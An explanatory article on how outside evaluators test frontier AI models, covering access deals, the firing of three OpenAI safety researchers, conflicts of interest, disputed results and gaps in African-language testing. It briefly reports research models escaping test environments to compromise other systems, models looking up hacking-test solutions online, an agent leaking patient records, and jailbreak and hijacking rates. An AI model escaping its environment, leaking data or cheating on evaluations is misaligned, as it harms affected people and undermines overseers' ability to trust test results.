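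Transluce will examine how good OpenAI's own tests of whether its models behave as intended are, and what those tests leave out. This is the closest any of the four comes to checking how a developer sets the conditions of its own evaluations. But the work will last only six weeks, with models, documents and researchers that OpenAI has approved in advance. Transluce also can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. The two organisations intend to follow this with about eight weeks of broader work in early 2027, which will include studying how test results affect decisions to release a model.

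Goodfire, which studies the internal workings of models, will help OpenAI monitor and debug its training runs. The work is mainly for OpenAI's researchers, although Goodfire will publish some findings. Mowshowitz thinks this looks much like contract work. It may well make OpenAI's models safer, but it is hard to describe as an independent check.

The table shows who controls each of the eight decisions in three of the cases. "Both" means the evaluator has a say but needs the developer's agreement or resources.

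| Decision | SecureBio's pre-release tests | METR's assessment at Anthropic | Apollo's assessment at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim | Both | Both | Both |
| Tasks or other evidence | SecureBio | Mostly Anthropic | Both |
| Version | Developer | Anthropic | OpenAI |
| Harness and budget | Both | Anthropic | Both |
| Scoring and interpretation | SecureBio | Mostly METR | Apollo |
| Pass mark | Developer | Anthropic | OpenAI |
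| Who runs the test | Evaluator, if invited | METR, by invitation | Apollo, by agreement |
| What readers see | SecureBio, with redactions | METR, with redactions | Apollo, with redactions |

More access doesn't necessarily give an evaluator more control. METR saw far more at Anthropic than SecureBio sees in a pre-release test, but SecureBio designs its own tasks, while METR had to work largely with measurements Anthropic had already made. Most of the rows would be blank for Accenture because Anthropic's announcement didn't settle those terms.

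Mowshowitz thinks these terms fall short of the employee-level access Altman promised because the evaluators can't read OpenAI's internal Slack messages, the projects are short, and none checks whether the company keeps its safety commitments. Three leaders of Transluce, including its chief executive, had signed the Forum's letter in a personal capacity. Two months later, Transluce accepted terms well below the letter's fifth condition, which suggests that even well-known evaluators have little bargaining power.

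Short visits can also affect how evaluators work. When OpenAI let researchers from the nonprofits METR and Redwood Research investigate the Hugging Face break-in, they initially had two days on site and ended up with six. According to Mother Jones, the researchers had so much material to review that they gave much of the analysis to AI agents, although they considered the agents' judgement significantly worse than a human researcher's.

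### The three dismissals at OpenAI

Embedded evaluators depend on employees who are willing to talk to them. Around the start of October 2026, OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. Korbak had been OpenAI's main technical contact for METR during the Hugging Face investigation, and Balesni had also worked on the investigation.

In a post reproduced in The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026), Korbak wrote that OpenAI had told him verbally that it was firing him for how he communicated with METR, without saying what he had done wrong or putting anything in writing. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he added. He believed the real reason was his months of warnings that OpenAI was losing the ability to monitor what its AI agents think.

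Balesni wrote that OpenAI told him in his exit call that it no longer trusted him because he spoke too much to outside safety organisations. He took this to imply that he had leaked intellectual property, which he denied. Wang wrote that the message to remaining employees was that anyone who raised concerns or worked closely with outside safety groups could be next.

OpenAI rejects this account. In a statement to the Wall Street Journal, which Mowshowitz quotes in *OpenAI Fires Three Safety Researchers*, it said its investigation had "confirmed that these individuals mishandled sensitive information outside established company procedures". It also said that the misconduct went beyond sharing information with an outside organisation, and that it had fired nobody for raising safety concerns. It later referred to a significant breach of trust.

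On 8 October, the three published a letter to OpenAI's safety leadership urging the company to keep working with outside researchers, preserve people's ability to monitor its models, and support open discussion between its safety researchers and those elsewhere. OpenAI replied that it agreed with these recommendations and remained committed to outside evaluation, as KJZZ's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026) reports.

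The public evidence doesn't show who is right. In its statement, OpenAI doesn't identify the information that the researchers allegedly mishandled, though it may have good reasons not to. The researchers can't prove the company's motive. Both could be partly right if the researchers broke a rule that OpenAI would have enforced less strictly against people it found less troublesome.

Whatever the reason, the dismissals could make it harder for evaluators to get information from staff. An engineer who isn't sure what counts as mishandling information will probably say less to METR or Apollo than the agreement allows. The ban on retaliation in the Forum's letter protects evaluators but not the employees who talk to them. A written list of what employees may discuss with evaluators would give employees more protection and make it easier for a company to show that someone had broken its rules.

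In his last week, Balesni asked colleagues why outside evaluators were having to negotiate with OpenAI over small improvements in their access when Altman had already promised access like an employee's. He wrote that nobody had a good answer. All three researchers later described the November agreements as a retreat from that promise.

### Conflicts that AEF-1 may miss

Bak-Coleman objects to the evaluators themselves. In a November 2026 post, he argued that the Forum's members have substantial ties to the AI industry through wealthy donors, their foundations, and people who move between companies and evaluators. Some people involved in the Forum responded by pointing him to AEF-1 and its rules on independence. After reading the standard, he argued in a second post on 3 December that the rules are full of loopholes.

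The checklist's question about employment is his clearest example. It covers only people who *simultaneously* work for a developer or competitor, so someone could answer "No" after leaving the developer last month, finishing a consulting contract or receiving a job offer. Scientific journals usually ask about the recent past as well. PNAS, for instance, asks authors about competing interests from the previous 48 months.

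One evaluator on METR's assessment of Anthropic was discussing a job with Anthropic, but the answer on the checklist was still "No". Bak-Coleman also points to a former OpenAI employee who joined METR and worked on its Frontier Risk Report, which covered OpenAI, though the report's checklist did not mention the previous job. A third person consulted for OpenAI before helping write a Transluce report that evaluated an OpenAI model.

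These cases show that the checklist is incomplete, but not that anyone changed a result. The job talks are public because METR disclosed them in the same report, in the section on how it carried out the assessment. AEF-1 also has a general rule that evaluators must clearly disclose relevant conflicts, and a pending job offer surely is one. But a less open evaluator could complete the checklist truthfully and leave the offer out. Adding recent jobs and current negotiations to the question would easily fix this.

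It is also hard to guess which way such a conflict would push an evaluator, so readers can't rule out bias just because a finding sounds alarming. METR's finding contradicted Anthropic's August risk report, so it doesn't look like a favour to a future employer. But METR published it two weeks before Anthropic sold shares to the public, and some investors may have been pleased to read that the company was improving its models twice as fast as before.

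AEF-1 forbids the developer under test from controlling the evaluator but does not expressly forbid a competitor from doing so. Bak-Coleman's second example is Goodfire, which took investment from Anthropic in April 2025 and now works inside OpenAI. If Anthropic still has its stake, AEF-1 would require Goodfire to disclose it but wouldn't stop the work. Bak-Coleman acknowledges that the public announcements don't show whether Anthropic has any control over Goodfire. American heart specialists have a stricter rule for the panels that write their guidelines, under which a panellist with ties to a competing drug's maker can join the discussion but can't vote on the recommendations affected.

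He also objects that AEF-1 lets an evaluator's donors own undisclosed stakes in AI companies. Critics including David Sacks, a former White House AI adviser, have similarly questioned METR's independence because of its ties to Anthropic's investors and staff. METR depends on donations and raised about $71 million in commitments in the six months to August 2026. It takes no payment for its evaluations and says it accepts no funding from AI companies or their executives.

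METR's funding rule covers companies and executives, so it wouldn't necessarily exclude a donor who had invested in Anthropic. Such a donor might profit if METR's reports made Anthropic look good, although METR's staff would gain nothing directly. The companies also give METR free access and tokens, which it uses for research and engineering as well as evaluations. A developer could withdraw this benefit, as it could a fee, but the conflict is smaller.

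Disclosure is least useful when the conflict of interest is the hope of future access. An evaluator with no money or job at stake may still soften a report because it hopes the developer will invite it back. Everyone who tests unreleased models has this conflict, so readers couldn't use its disclosure to tell which evaluators had softened their reports. The Forum's ban on retaliation might cover a developer that dropped a critical evaluator, but the developer could always say it preferred someone with different expertise.

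METR's history with Anthropic gives some reason to think an evaluator can criticise a developer without losing access. In May 2026, METR published its unfavourable review of Anthropic's first risk report. Three months later, Anthropic gave METR the deepest access it had ever had. But METR is unusually well known, and shutting it out would have attracted attention. A small evaluator hoping for its first invitation can't count on the same treatment.

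## When are outside evaluators wrong, and who checks them?

An evaluator that takes nothing from a developer can still be wrong. Trust in an evaluator depends on its competence, honesty and independence, and on whether other people can check its work. Similarly, someone who believes a doctor about a rash relies on the doctor to know about skin, tell the truth and earn no commission on the cream, and it helps that a second doctor could examine the same rash.

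Independence removes a motive for softening the result, but it doesn't guarantee a good harness or a sensible set of tasks. Developers often know more about testing their own models, so a reader may have to choose between a skilled evaluator with a stake in the result and a less skilled independent evaluator. In either case, a second test can expose a false result, whether it came from dishonesty or a mistake.

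Some evaluators' work is easier to check than others'. Buck, who works at Redwood Research and posts on LessWrong, separates evaluators who produce new facts, such as a test score, from those who analyse existing evidence. Another team can rerun a test if it has the model and the questions, but it can redo an analysis only if it can see the evidence. Some reports leave out private facts that their conclusions are based on, as METR's redacted assessment of Anthropic did to some extent. Buck calls this "evidence-laundering", but doesn't mean it as a criticism.

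Undisclosed evidence is a bigger problem when the evaluator can act on it. In June 2026, the US government ordered Anthropic to cut off access to Fable 5 on national security grounds, days after launch. The Washington Examiner's *The uncomfortable truth behind AI debate* (2026) reports that Anthropic disputed the danger of the technique the government had flagged, noted that rival models could do the same, and said the government had shown almost none of its evidence. The government may have been right, but the public had no way to tell, even though the government was independent of Anthropic.

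### The experimenters' regress

Checking can fail even when a second team has everything it needs. In the 1970s, the sociologist Harry Collins studied physicists trying to detect gravitational waves, which are tiny ripples in space. The physicist Joseph Weber had announced that his detectors were picking them up, but other teams built similar detectors and found nothing. Either Weber was wrong or the other teams had built bad detectors. To know whether a good detector should have found waves, the physicists needed to know whether the waves were there, which was what they were using the detectors to find out. Collins called this circle the experimenters' regress.

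AI evaluators can get stuck in the same way. Suppose two teams test whether a model can break into a company's network, and only one reports that it can. The other team thinks the model was given too many hints, and is told in return that its own harness was poor. Both teams would accept the result of a good test, but they judge whether a test is good partly by whether its result matches what they already believe.

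One way to check a test is to calibrate it, which means trying it on cases where the answer is already known. When physicists examined Weber's claim to have detected gravitational waves, they fed pulses of known strength into their detectors, and his method of analysing the data was worse than his rivals' at finding them. Weber replied that real waves might not look like the pulses. This is a fair objection to any calibration, because calibration works only if the known cases resemble the unknown ones. Plainer mistakes also hurt Weber's case. For example, he had reported signals that reached his detector and another team's at the same moment, but the teams had used different time zones, so the signals were about four hours apart. Physicists first detected gravitational waves in 2015, with far more sensitive instruments.

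An AI company can create a known case by training a model to misbehave. In 2025, Anthropic gave a model a hidden objective and asked four teams to find it. Three succeeded, and the fourth, which had no access to the model's weights or training data, did not. Weber's objection applies too, since an objective that arises by accident may be harder to spot than one that researchers planted.

Replication is another way to check an outside evaluator's result. If a second team changes the harness or the answer format and gets the same result, the original choice probably didn't produce it. If the result changes, both teams can look for the reason in what the second team changed.

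### Apple's puzzles

In June 2025, Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple concluded in *The Illusion of Thinking* that the leading AI models of the time could no longer reason once a problem became complex enough. They tested models from OpenAI, Anthropic and DeepSeek on four puzzles that they could make harder step by step. In one, the Tower of Hanoi, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, using a third peg as a spare and never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. A stack of *n* disks takes at least 2ⁿ − 1 moves, which is 31 for five disks, 255 for eight and 1,023 for ten.

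The researchers gave most of the models up to 64,000 tokens and analysed 25 attempts at each puzzle. Accuracy fell to almost zero with about eight or more disks, which the paper called a "complete accuracy collapse". The models also wrote less reasoning as the puzzles approached the difficulty at which they failed, although they had plenty of tokens left. Newspapers including the Guardian and the Wall Street Journal covered the findings.

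A reply published within days, *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* (Lawsen, 2025), found that some of the puzzles had no solution. In River Crossing, actors and their agents have to cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with someone else's agent unless their own agent is there too. This is impossible for six or more pairs if the boat holds only three people, but Apple's software had marked the models wrong for failing to do it.

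Lawsen also argued that the models hit their token limit. Each move takes about ten tokens to write, so a full solution for 13 disks needs about 82,000, which is over the limit. But the solution for eight disks needs only about 2,550. Lawsen's first draft had overestimated how much the models had to write. In the corrected version, Lawsen conceded that they failed well before the limit and suggested instead that they chose to stop early, quoting a model that had cut its answer short to avoid making it too long.

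Finally, Lawsen changed the format of the answer. When the prompt asked for a short program that prints the moves, several models did very well with 15 disks, using fewer than 5,000 tokens. Lawsen admitted running too few trials for strong statistical evidence.

Apple's team defended the paper but revised it, dropping the impossible River Crossing puzzles and the Tower of Hanoi puzzles with more than 12 disks. They pointed out that the models had mostly failed River Crossing with as few as three pairs, which takes only 11 moves. In the Tower of Hanoi with eight disks, the first wrong move usually came at around move 40 or 50. A model that had stopped to save space would instead have left a correct but unfinished list. The models did no better when the researchers gave them the method and asked them only to carry it out.

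The researchers also rejected letting models solve the puzzles by writing programs. They compared the argument for it to a student's complaint about having to integrate by hand in an exam when software could do it instantly. The teacher already knows the answer and wants to see whether the student understands the method. Lawsen could reply that a student who writes the software understands the method well.

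Neither side's argument fully explains why accuracy fell so sharply. Apple counted a solution as wrong if it contained a single wrong move. If a model gets each move right 99% of the time, independently of the others, it will solve five disks (31 moves) 73% of the time and eight disks (255 moves) only 8% of the time. Its ability would seem to collapse even though it was no worse at any single move. Apple's team reran DeepSeek-R1 without randomness in its choice of words, and it still failed at about the same point. That makes random slips an unlikely explanation, but a model can also make occasional mistakes without any randomness.

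In *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, a third team (Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues, 2025) reran two of the puzzles. They asked Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, so that the length of the answer would not be a problem. The model still struggled with about eight or more disks, which supports Apple's conclusion. When two copies of the model took turns, they did worse and often moved the same disks back and forth without making progress.

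River Crossing gave the opposite result. When the researchers used only solvable puzzles, Gemini could get 100 pairs across with a boat that held four. It had the most trouble with four or five pairs and a boat that held three. With a boat for four, one pair can stay aboard and ferry the others across one pair at a time, so the number of pairs was a poor measure of difficulty. However, Gemini wasn't one of the models Apple tested, and it may have been better at the puzzle than they were.

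The impossible puzzles were a clear mistake, and Lawsen could find it because Apple had published the rules. Lawsen's co-writer, Anthropic's Claude Opus, did most of the writing, and Apple had tested another Claude model. But independence matters much less when readers can easily check the claim themselves, and anyone can check whether six pairs can cross the river.

The Tower of Hanoi failures were real, but they show only that the models of early 2025 made mistakes in long lists of moves, a much narrower finding than the paper's title suggests. More trials would not have settled whether writing a correct program counts as solving the puzzle, because the two sides disagreed about what a good test of reasoning was. This is an example of Collins's circle.

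### The US government tests DeepSeek

The American government had a clear interest in the result when it tested DeepSeek, a Chinese developer, in 2025. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which is part of NIST, compared three DeepSeek models with three from OpenAI and one from Anthropic on 19 benchmarks, some of them private. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* summarises the results:

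- The best American model solved over 20% more of the software engineering and cyber tasks than the best DeepSeek model.
- With a common jailbreaking technique, DeepSeek's most secure model responded to 94% of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8% for the American models.
- AI agents built on that DeepSeek model were 12 times as likely as those built on leading American models to obey malicious instructions that hijacked their task.
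- DeepSeek's models repeated four times as many inaccurate Chinese Communist Party narratives.
- One American model cost 35% less to use for similar performance. Axios' *AI standards institute sounds alarm over DeepSeek* (2025) identifies it as GPT-5 mini.

President Trump's AI Action Plan had directed CAISI to evaluate Chinese models, and NIST describes the centre as a key part of its efforts to advance American leadership in AI. Howard Lutnick, the Secretary of Commerce, presented CAISI's report as a test of "American vs. adversary AI" and said it showed that "American AI dominates". But MeriTalk's *CAISI Report Finds American AI Dominates, DeepSeek Lags* quotes CAISI's own warnings that the measurements had known limitations and that the report did not claim any model was superior in general.

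In *The Demonization of DeepSeek*, Hartford called CAISI's report "a political hit piece disguised as science". Hartford makes uncensored open models, so he has a stake in the dispute. He objected that nobody can reproduce results from private benchmarks, that CAISI left out other open models such as Llama and Mistral, and that it looked for Chinese bias in the models but not for American bias. He also stressed that the report contained no evidence of spyware or back doors.

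The objections vary in strength. CAISI did include one open model, OpenAI's gpt-oss, though a single American model can't show whether DeepSeek is unusual among open ones. The point that DeepSeek contains no spyware answers a claim that was circulating online, but NIST's findings don't include that claim. The objection about bias is stronger, because an evaluator that looks for only one government's propaganda can report every result accurately and still give readers a one-sided picture, as a developer can by choosing which benchmarks to publish.

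The government's interest in the result is a reason to check it, but doesn't make it false. Checking is easier than usual because DeepSeek publishes its models' weights, so anyone with enough computing power can try jailbreaking them. Publishing the weights also means DeepSeek lacks the control that developers have in most outside tests. CAISI didn't need its permission and could choose almost every condition itself.

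### A better test of a later model

By May 2026, CAISI had a more convincing method. It tested DeepSeek V4 Pro with the settings that DeepSeek recommends and first reproduced one of the company's published scores (CAISI, 2026). A failure to match that score would have suggested that CAISI had set up the model incorrectly. CAISI had also committed to its benchmarks in advance, so it couldn't drop the ones on which V4 did well.

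DeepSeek's own results suggested that V4 was about as good as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.4, which were about two months old. CAISI concluded that V4 was closer to GPT-5, which was about eight months old. Its scores for Opus 4.6 and V4 show where the difference comes from:

| Benchmark | Claude Opus 4.6 | DeepSeek V4 Pro |
|---|---|---|
| Hacking challenges | 46% | 32% |
| SWE-Bench Verified (fixing software) | 79% | 74% |
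| PortBench (rewriting programs in another language) | 60% | 44% |
| ARC-AGI-2 (abstract puzzles) | 63% | 46% |
| FrontierScience | 72% | 74% |
| GPQA-Diamond (science questions) | 91% | 90% |
| Three mathematics contests | 92–95% | 96–97% |

V4 kept up in mathematics and science but fell behind elsewhere. CAISI gave each of five subject areas equal weight, so the three mathematics contests counted for a fifth of the total. V4 trails Opus 4.6 with either weighting, by about 5 points in a plain average of all nine scores and by about 8 when the five areas count equally.

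The choice of harness is a more serious worry, because CAISI ran the hacking and software tasks in a single general-purpose harness with a fixed token budget, and V4 might have done better in another. CAISI says its scores on SWE-Bench Verified tend to be lower than other evaluators', probably because of its prompts, harness and budget. It also estimated V4's hacking score from only some of the tasks. Outsiders can't rerun PortBench, which CAISI built and keeps private.

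The abstract puzzles are better evidence because they come from a separate organisation, the ARC Prize Foundation, and CAISI lists them among its held-out benchmarks. V4 still scored 17 points lower on them. V4 was probably further behind than DeepSeek's chosen benchmarks suggested, though the eight-month figure depends on which tests CAISI chose.

CAISI has also published results that don't suit its government, which gives readers some reason to believe its other findings. It found V4 cheaper to use than the closest American model on five of seven benchmarks. In July, it reported that GLM-5.2, another Chinese model, appeared potentially harder to hijack and jailbreak than other open Chinese models, although its safeguards blocked fewer sensitive biology questions than American models' did. CAISI also made a correction that counted against American models. When its staff read through records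 of an older hacking test, they found three cases in which GPT-5 had looked up a solution online, one in which o3 had, and none for any DeepSeek model, as NIST reports.

### Which mistakes developers report

Developers and their staff sometimes complain that outsiders make a model look worse than it is by testing it badly. They can be right. Opus 4.5's score on CORE-Bench nearly doubled when the benchmark's team switched to a different harness that an Anthropic researcher had suggested.

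*Toward a better evaluations ecosystem* proposes that an outside auditor run the model in both the company's preferred harness and a standard one, and publish both scores. Readers could then see how much the result depends on the harness without having to decide who is right in a dispute over the evaluator's competence. They would still have to decide which score matters for their purpose.

Developers have much less reason to complain when a bad test makes a dangerous model look harmless, and their staff may be the only people who know that a better harness would have doubled its score. Evaluators are therefore more likely to hear about errors that hurt a developer than about errors that help it, and correcting only the first kind would leave the results too favourable overall. An evaluator could reduce this problem by asking the developer for its own best score on every dangerous-capability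 test and publishing it alongside the evaluator's score.

Evaluators face a related problem when a developer discloses too little to judge. If they make their best guess, a company with something to hide does better by staying silent. If they assume the worst, they may misjudge a company that is merely secretive. Buck's example is AI Lab Watch, which rated Google poorly on security because Google had disclosed little about it. Some people at Google DeepMind, who knew more than the rating reflected, found the ratings less credible as a result. An evaluator can avoid this by giving separate marks for what it knows about the company's safety and how much the company disclosed.

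### The case against relying on evaluations

Some critics think these problems are so serious that governments and the public shouldn't rely on evaluations at all. Evaluators' own statements partly support this view. Alex Mallen, a researcher at Redwood Research, told NPR that it is very hard to make sure results are informative about a model outside the specific settings of the test. Anka Reuel, a Stanford researcher who studies evaluations, said that people haven't worked out how to evaluate even the simplest AI effectively. Testing whole systems, or several AI agents working together, adds more sources of variation.

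An evaluation can do harm by reassuring people. The UK's AISI helped evaluate GPT-5.5 and found a way past its safeguards. Transformer's *GPT-5.5 and the broken state of government evals* (2026) reports that AISI could not properly test whether the final version of those safeguards worked. Someone who heard only that a respected government institute had tested the model might have assumed that the institute had properly tested the final safeguards.

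Outside tests may also miss the most important events. OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta all disclosed in 2026 that research models had escaped their test environments and compromised other organisations' systems. In *Who checks what AI can do?*, Holz credits the companies for reporting this but points out that nobody outside them could have discovered, reproduced or verified it.

A more radical objection is that companies should have to show that their models are safe before releasing them. If a company may release a model unless somebody shows that it is dangerous, the public depends on a few small organisations finding the danger in time. These critics also think that evaluations draw money and talent away from the campaign for laws that would require companies to prove safety. *The White House Wants to Vet AI Models* (Hatheway, 2026) argues more narrowly that a review without consequences isn't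 meaningful oversight.

The usual reply is that having no evaluations would be worse. Manheim, in *Evaluating AI is Hard; Not Evaluating AI is Stupid*, accepts that evaluations give policymakers less than ideal information, but considers this far better than making policy with no evidence. A law that requires safe models also needs people who can test them, and such a law is easier to write if those people already exist. Shifting the burden of proof to companies would make good tests more necessary, because companies could hardly prove their models safe without evaluations.

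Others think the problem is mainly how people read the results. Salaudeen, Reuel and colleagues (2025), in *Validating Claims About AI*, argue that policymakers should demand evidence that supports the specific claim a company makes. If a company says a model shows "graduate-level reasoning", a score on graduate exam questions may support only a claim about exam questions. Batalis (2026), in *What Did We Actually Measure?*, recommends asking what the researchers measured and what claims that supports, as scientists learn to do with any experiment. Readers can answer these questions only if evaluators describe their methods. ISED's *What information should AI evaluators share?*, a guide from the governments' testing network, treats good reporting as necessary for informed decisions.

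The critics are more convincing about passes than about failures. A working jailbreak proves more than a search that finds none, so evaluations are already useful for finding dangers, but nobody should treat them as certificates of safety. The reply also leaves part of the objection about the burden of proof unanswered. If no test can yet show that a model is safe, "the evaluators found nothing" is a weak reason to release a very dangerous kind of model.

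### From access to action

Shortly after several companies had promised outside evaluators more access, Brookings' *In AI evaluation, access is not evidence* (September 2026) asked how to make sure the results would be useful. An evaluator can spend months inside a company, read thousands of documents and still learn little about whether its models are safe. To produce evidence, the evaluator has to choose a claim to test, decide what would count against it, look for that, and report enough for someone else to judge the answer. A company can truthfully announce that evaluators are working in its offices before they have done any of this.

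Evidence also has to reach someone who acts on it. The largest attempt to find out whether it does is the Belfer Center's *Do Third-Party Frontier AI Evaluations Matter?*, published in November 2026 by Stephen Casper and three colleagues. They collected 449 reports by government institutes, academics and evaluation organisations from March 2023 to August 2026, containing 1,120 findings. They classed 211 of the findings as possible safety hazards under the companies' own safety frameworks, and 179 of those met their criteria for significant risk.

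For 154 of the 179, or 86%, the researchers found no specific and proportionate response that the company had publicly documented. A response counted only if the company described a particular fix, such as a new safeguard or a change to the model, and said the finding had prompted it. By their count, 40 of the 211 findings had some influence on government policy, and only one led to binding action.

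These figures don't show that companies ignored 86% of the problems. A company may fix a flaw quietly to avoid alerting attackers, or fix it without crediting whoever found it. It may also have good reason to think the evaluator was wrong. But neither readers nor evaluators can tell these cases apart from neglect. Evaluators who never hear whether their findings were correct lose one of their best chances to calibrate their methods.

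Casper and colleagues recommend formal arrangements for access, response, repair and follow-up, modelled on oversight of food, drugs, energy, transport and finance. Requiring companies to respond in writing would put pressure on both them and the evaluators. A company that accepted a finding would have to say what it had changed, and one that rejected it would have to explain what was wrong with the test. One short public reply was enough to get the impossible River Crossing puzzles removed.

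## Whose risks and languages do the tests leave out?

Whoever controls the design of an evaluation can also leave a risk out. Outsiders can find faults in a published test, as Lawsen did with Apple's, but if no test covers a risk, they have nothing to correct.

*Why the Global AI Safety Agenda Cannot See African Harms* (Orembo, 2026) describes deployment risks, which depend on where and how people use a model: a credit-scoring system that quietly excludes informal workers, an automated welfare system that allows no appeal, and a medical translation model that fails in a language nobody tested. Most international tests instead check for dangerous abilities in the model itself, such as deceiving people or helping to make biological weapons. Orembo, who works at Research ICT Africa, considers those concerns legitimate but points out that a model could pass every such test and still do harm once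 a bank or a ministry starts using it.

### Kenya's fraud tasks

In July 2025, government institutes from eight countries and the European Commission, all members of the governments' International Network, jointly tested AI agents. Singapore led the testing on fraud and leaks of sensitive information, and the UK led the testing on cyberattacks.

The fraud and leakage tests described in *Advancing Methodologies for Agentic Evaluations Across Domains* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) used 156 tasks in English and eight other languages. Most tasks came from public benchmarks, but Kenya's institute added its own risks by writing ten new tasks on fraud, including phishing and impersonation, and built the simulated tools for them. Kenyan staff also translated the tasks into Kiswahili (Swahili) and graded the agents' behaviour in that language, but Singapore ran the models, wrote the grading guide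 and led the analysis.

Kenyan graders found that the larger of the two agents handled 51% of the tasks safely in Kiswahili and the smaller one 20%. The larger agent sometimes shared patients' records for "research purposes" without checking who would receive them or whether the patients had agreed. The smaller one refused none of the 29 malicious requests for sensitive information.

On most kinds of task, two AI judges disagreed with human graders of the same work most often in Telugu, Hindi and Kiswahili. Kenya's own analysis found that the judges disagreed with its graders on 34% of fraud tasks and 45% of leakage tasks, compared with 12% and 27% in Korea's analysis of Korean. One of the judges was a model whose developer claims support only for English.

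These errors matter because the judges were usually too lenient. In Japanese, one judge rated an agent's responses to malicious requests as safe 58% of the time, while human graders rated them safe 44% of the time. An institute that relied on the judge alone would have thought the agent safer than it was. But disagreement doesn't always mean the judge was wrong. Many of the Kiswahili leakage tasks failed for technical reasons, such as a missing file, and it is hard to say whether an agent would have behaved safely if the file had been there.

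The UK AI Security Institute says the institutes ran this exercise mainly to improve their methods. The exercise met that aim by showing that an AI judge needs to be checked separately in each language.

### Who designs the tests and who runs them

Adan and colleagues looked for the same division of work elsewhere. They searched for African AI evaluation projects from November 2022 to December 2025, examined 47 candidates in detail and kept twelve. Three researchers coded each project independently from public documents and settled disagreements by discussion. They recorded who had design authority and who had infrastructure authority (control of what the test runs on). They also coded the role of every member institute in the network's three joint tests, which gave 29 records.

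They found four arrangements:

| Arrangement | Who designs the test | Who controls what it runs on | Example |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extractive collaboration | Others, wholly or partly | Others | Kenya in the 2025 agent test |
| Dependent innovation | The evaluator | Others, or nobody | Uhura, a test of science knowledge and truthfulness in six African languages |
| Constrained independence | The evaluator | The evaluator, at least in part | Sunbird AI's tests of speech recognition in Uganda |
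| Execution without design | Others | The evaluator | The EU AI Office in the 2025 agent test |

Only the joint tests used the last arrangement. In the first, African participants typically supply data or labour for someone else's study. Hospitals in five African countries collected ultrasound scans of 120 patients for a study of whether an AI model trained in Spain would work on them. Ten clinicians and researchers from African institutions became co-authors for collecting the images, but a team in Barcelona designed the study and did all the analysis. The analysis needed only one ordinary graphics card, so expensive hardware can't have kept the African hospitals from doing more.

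Adan and colleagues' main finding is that projects with design authority but no infrastructure authority were at most partially independent. They define independence as the ability to choose what to test, run the tests, publish the results and keep going without anyone else's approval. Uhura's team, for instance, designed its own benchmark but tested OpenAI's and Anthropic's models through the companies' online services, with free credits from OpenAI. Only Sunbird AI and SAfriSenti, a South African university project that measures how well models recognise sentiment in tweets, rated high on independence.

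Adan and colleagues acknowledge that this finding is partly true by definition, because an evaluator who can't run a test can't be fully independent in their sense. The finding also depends on how they classified funding. They counted a charitable grant as the evaluator's own resource, but not a company's credits, because the provider can withdraw those. This is reasonable for a single project, but grants run out too. Sunbird AI relied on a grant, so a rule that excluded grants would leave SAfriSenti, which used university computers and paid cloud services, as the only clear case of high independence.

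Twelve projects are too few for statistical analysis and aren't a representative sample. Public documents may leave out work an institute did, and they can't show why it didn't do more.

Most members of the network are rich, so the joint tests help to separate control over an evaluation from national wealth. The institutes that led each exercise also ran the models. Among the other members, Australia, France, South Korea and the EU AI Office ran models in at least one exercise, but the documents show no model runs by Kenya or Canada. Both countries mainly translated tasks, graded answers and analysed results. A lack of national wealth can't explain Canada's role. Either country may also have preferred this work.

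Adan and colleagues also point out that automated scoring was worst in languages whose speakers had little control over the test. India isn't a member of the network, so no Indian institute took part in testing Telugu or Hindi. But *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (2026), which reports an earlier joint test, fits this pattern less well. The automated scorer in that test disagreed with people most often in Japanese (18.9%), although Japan's institute had co-led the exercise, and second most often in Telugu (15.0%). A language may be hard for an automated scorer no matter who runs the test, but an institute that controls the test can more easily replace a bad scorer.

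### Which harms get reported

Developers also decide which harms to report. Reuel, Ghosh and colleagues (2025), in *Who Evaluates AI's Social Impacts?*, examined 186 reports that developers published when they released a model, along with 248 later sources, mostly from outsiders. They scored each for how much detail it gave on seven subjects:

- bias and stereotypes
- sensitive content, such as hate speech
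- unequal performance for different groups
- environmental costs
- privacy
- financial costs
- the working conditions of people who label data and moderate content

A source scored 0 if it didn't mention a subject and 3 if it described an evaluation well enough for readers to understand it. Developers' release reports averaged 0.77 and outside evaluations 2.64. Part of this gap probably exists because the researchers found the outside evaluations by searching for peer-reviewed papers on each subject. A paper about bias will say a lot about bias, while a developer's report covers the whole model and scores 0 on every subject it skips.

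The changes over time are harder to explain this way. Meta described its bias tests in detail for its early Llama models but only vaguely for its most recent one in the sample. Reporting on environmental impact has fallen sharply since 2023, even though developers had shown they could do it. The decline hasn't been steady on every subject. The average score for bias rose from 0.32 to 1.09 between the second and third quarters of 2025, though only 11 models came out in the third quarter.

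Reuel and colleagues interviewed ten people from organisations that develop models. One said that companies often run such evaluations only if they "support product adoption, directly affect business metrics, or if regulation forces us". Another said that the environment had become a touchy subject and that companies didn't want to look bad. Sensitive content received the most consistent attention, which interviewees linked to companies' fear for their reputations. A model that works slightly worse for one group may never make the news, so it is less likely to embarrass its maker than a chatbot that insults a customer.

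Outsiders can test a released model for bias, but they can't learn from its answers how much its data labellers earned. Only 8% of developers' reports included anything about the labellers' work, and outsiders published almost nothing on it. Outsiders also concentrate on popular models, mostly American ones, followed by Chinese ones, so a model that matters a lot in one small country may get no outside scrutiny.

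These scores measure what developers disclose, not how well they test. A company may have examined its model carefully for bias and kept the results private, but then a hospital choosing between two models can't use them.

### Tests that take the place of standards

A developer's own choice of tests can come to look like a rule that others agreed to. *AI Evaluation and the Standards Metaphor* (Abdu and Jacobs, 2026) compares AI evaluations with technical standards, such as those for medical devices. A standards body usually brings together manufacturers, customers, regulators and other experts, who agree on what a product should do, and evaluators then check whether it does. In AI, a company often writes the test first, and people treat it as the standard even though nobody outside the company agreed to it.

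A company might write a child-safety test in English and report that its model passed. In doing so, the company has decided which dangers to children count, how much failure is acceptable, and that testing in other languages can wait. Abdu and Jacobs argue that such choices are political, and that presenting them as technical makes AI experts look like experts on child safety too.

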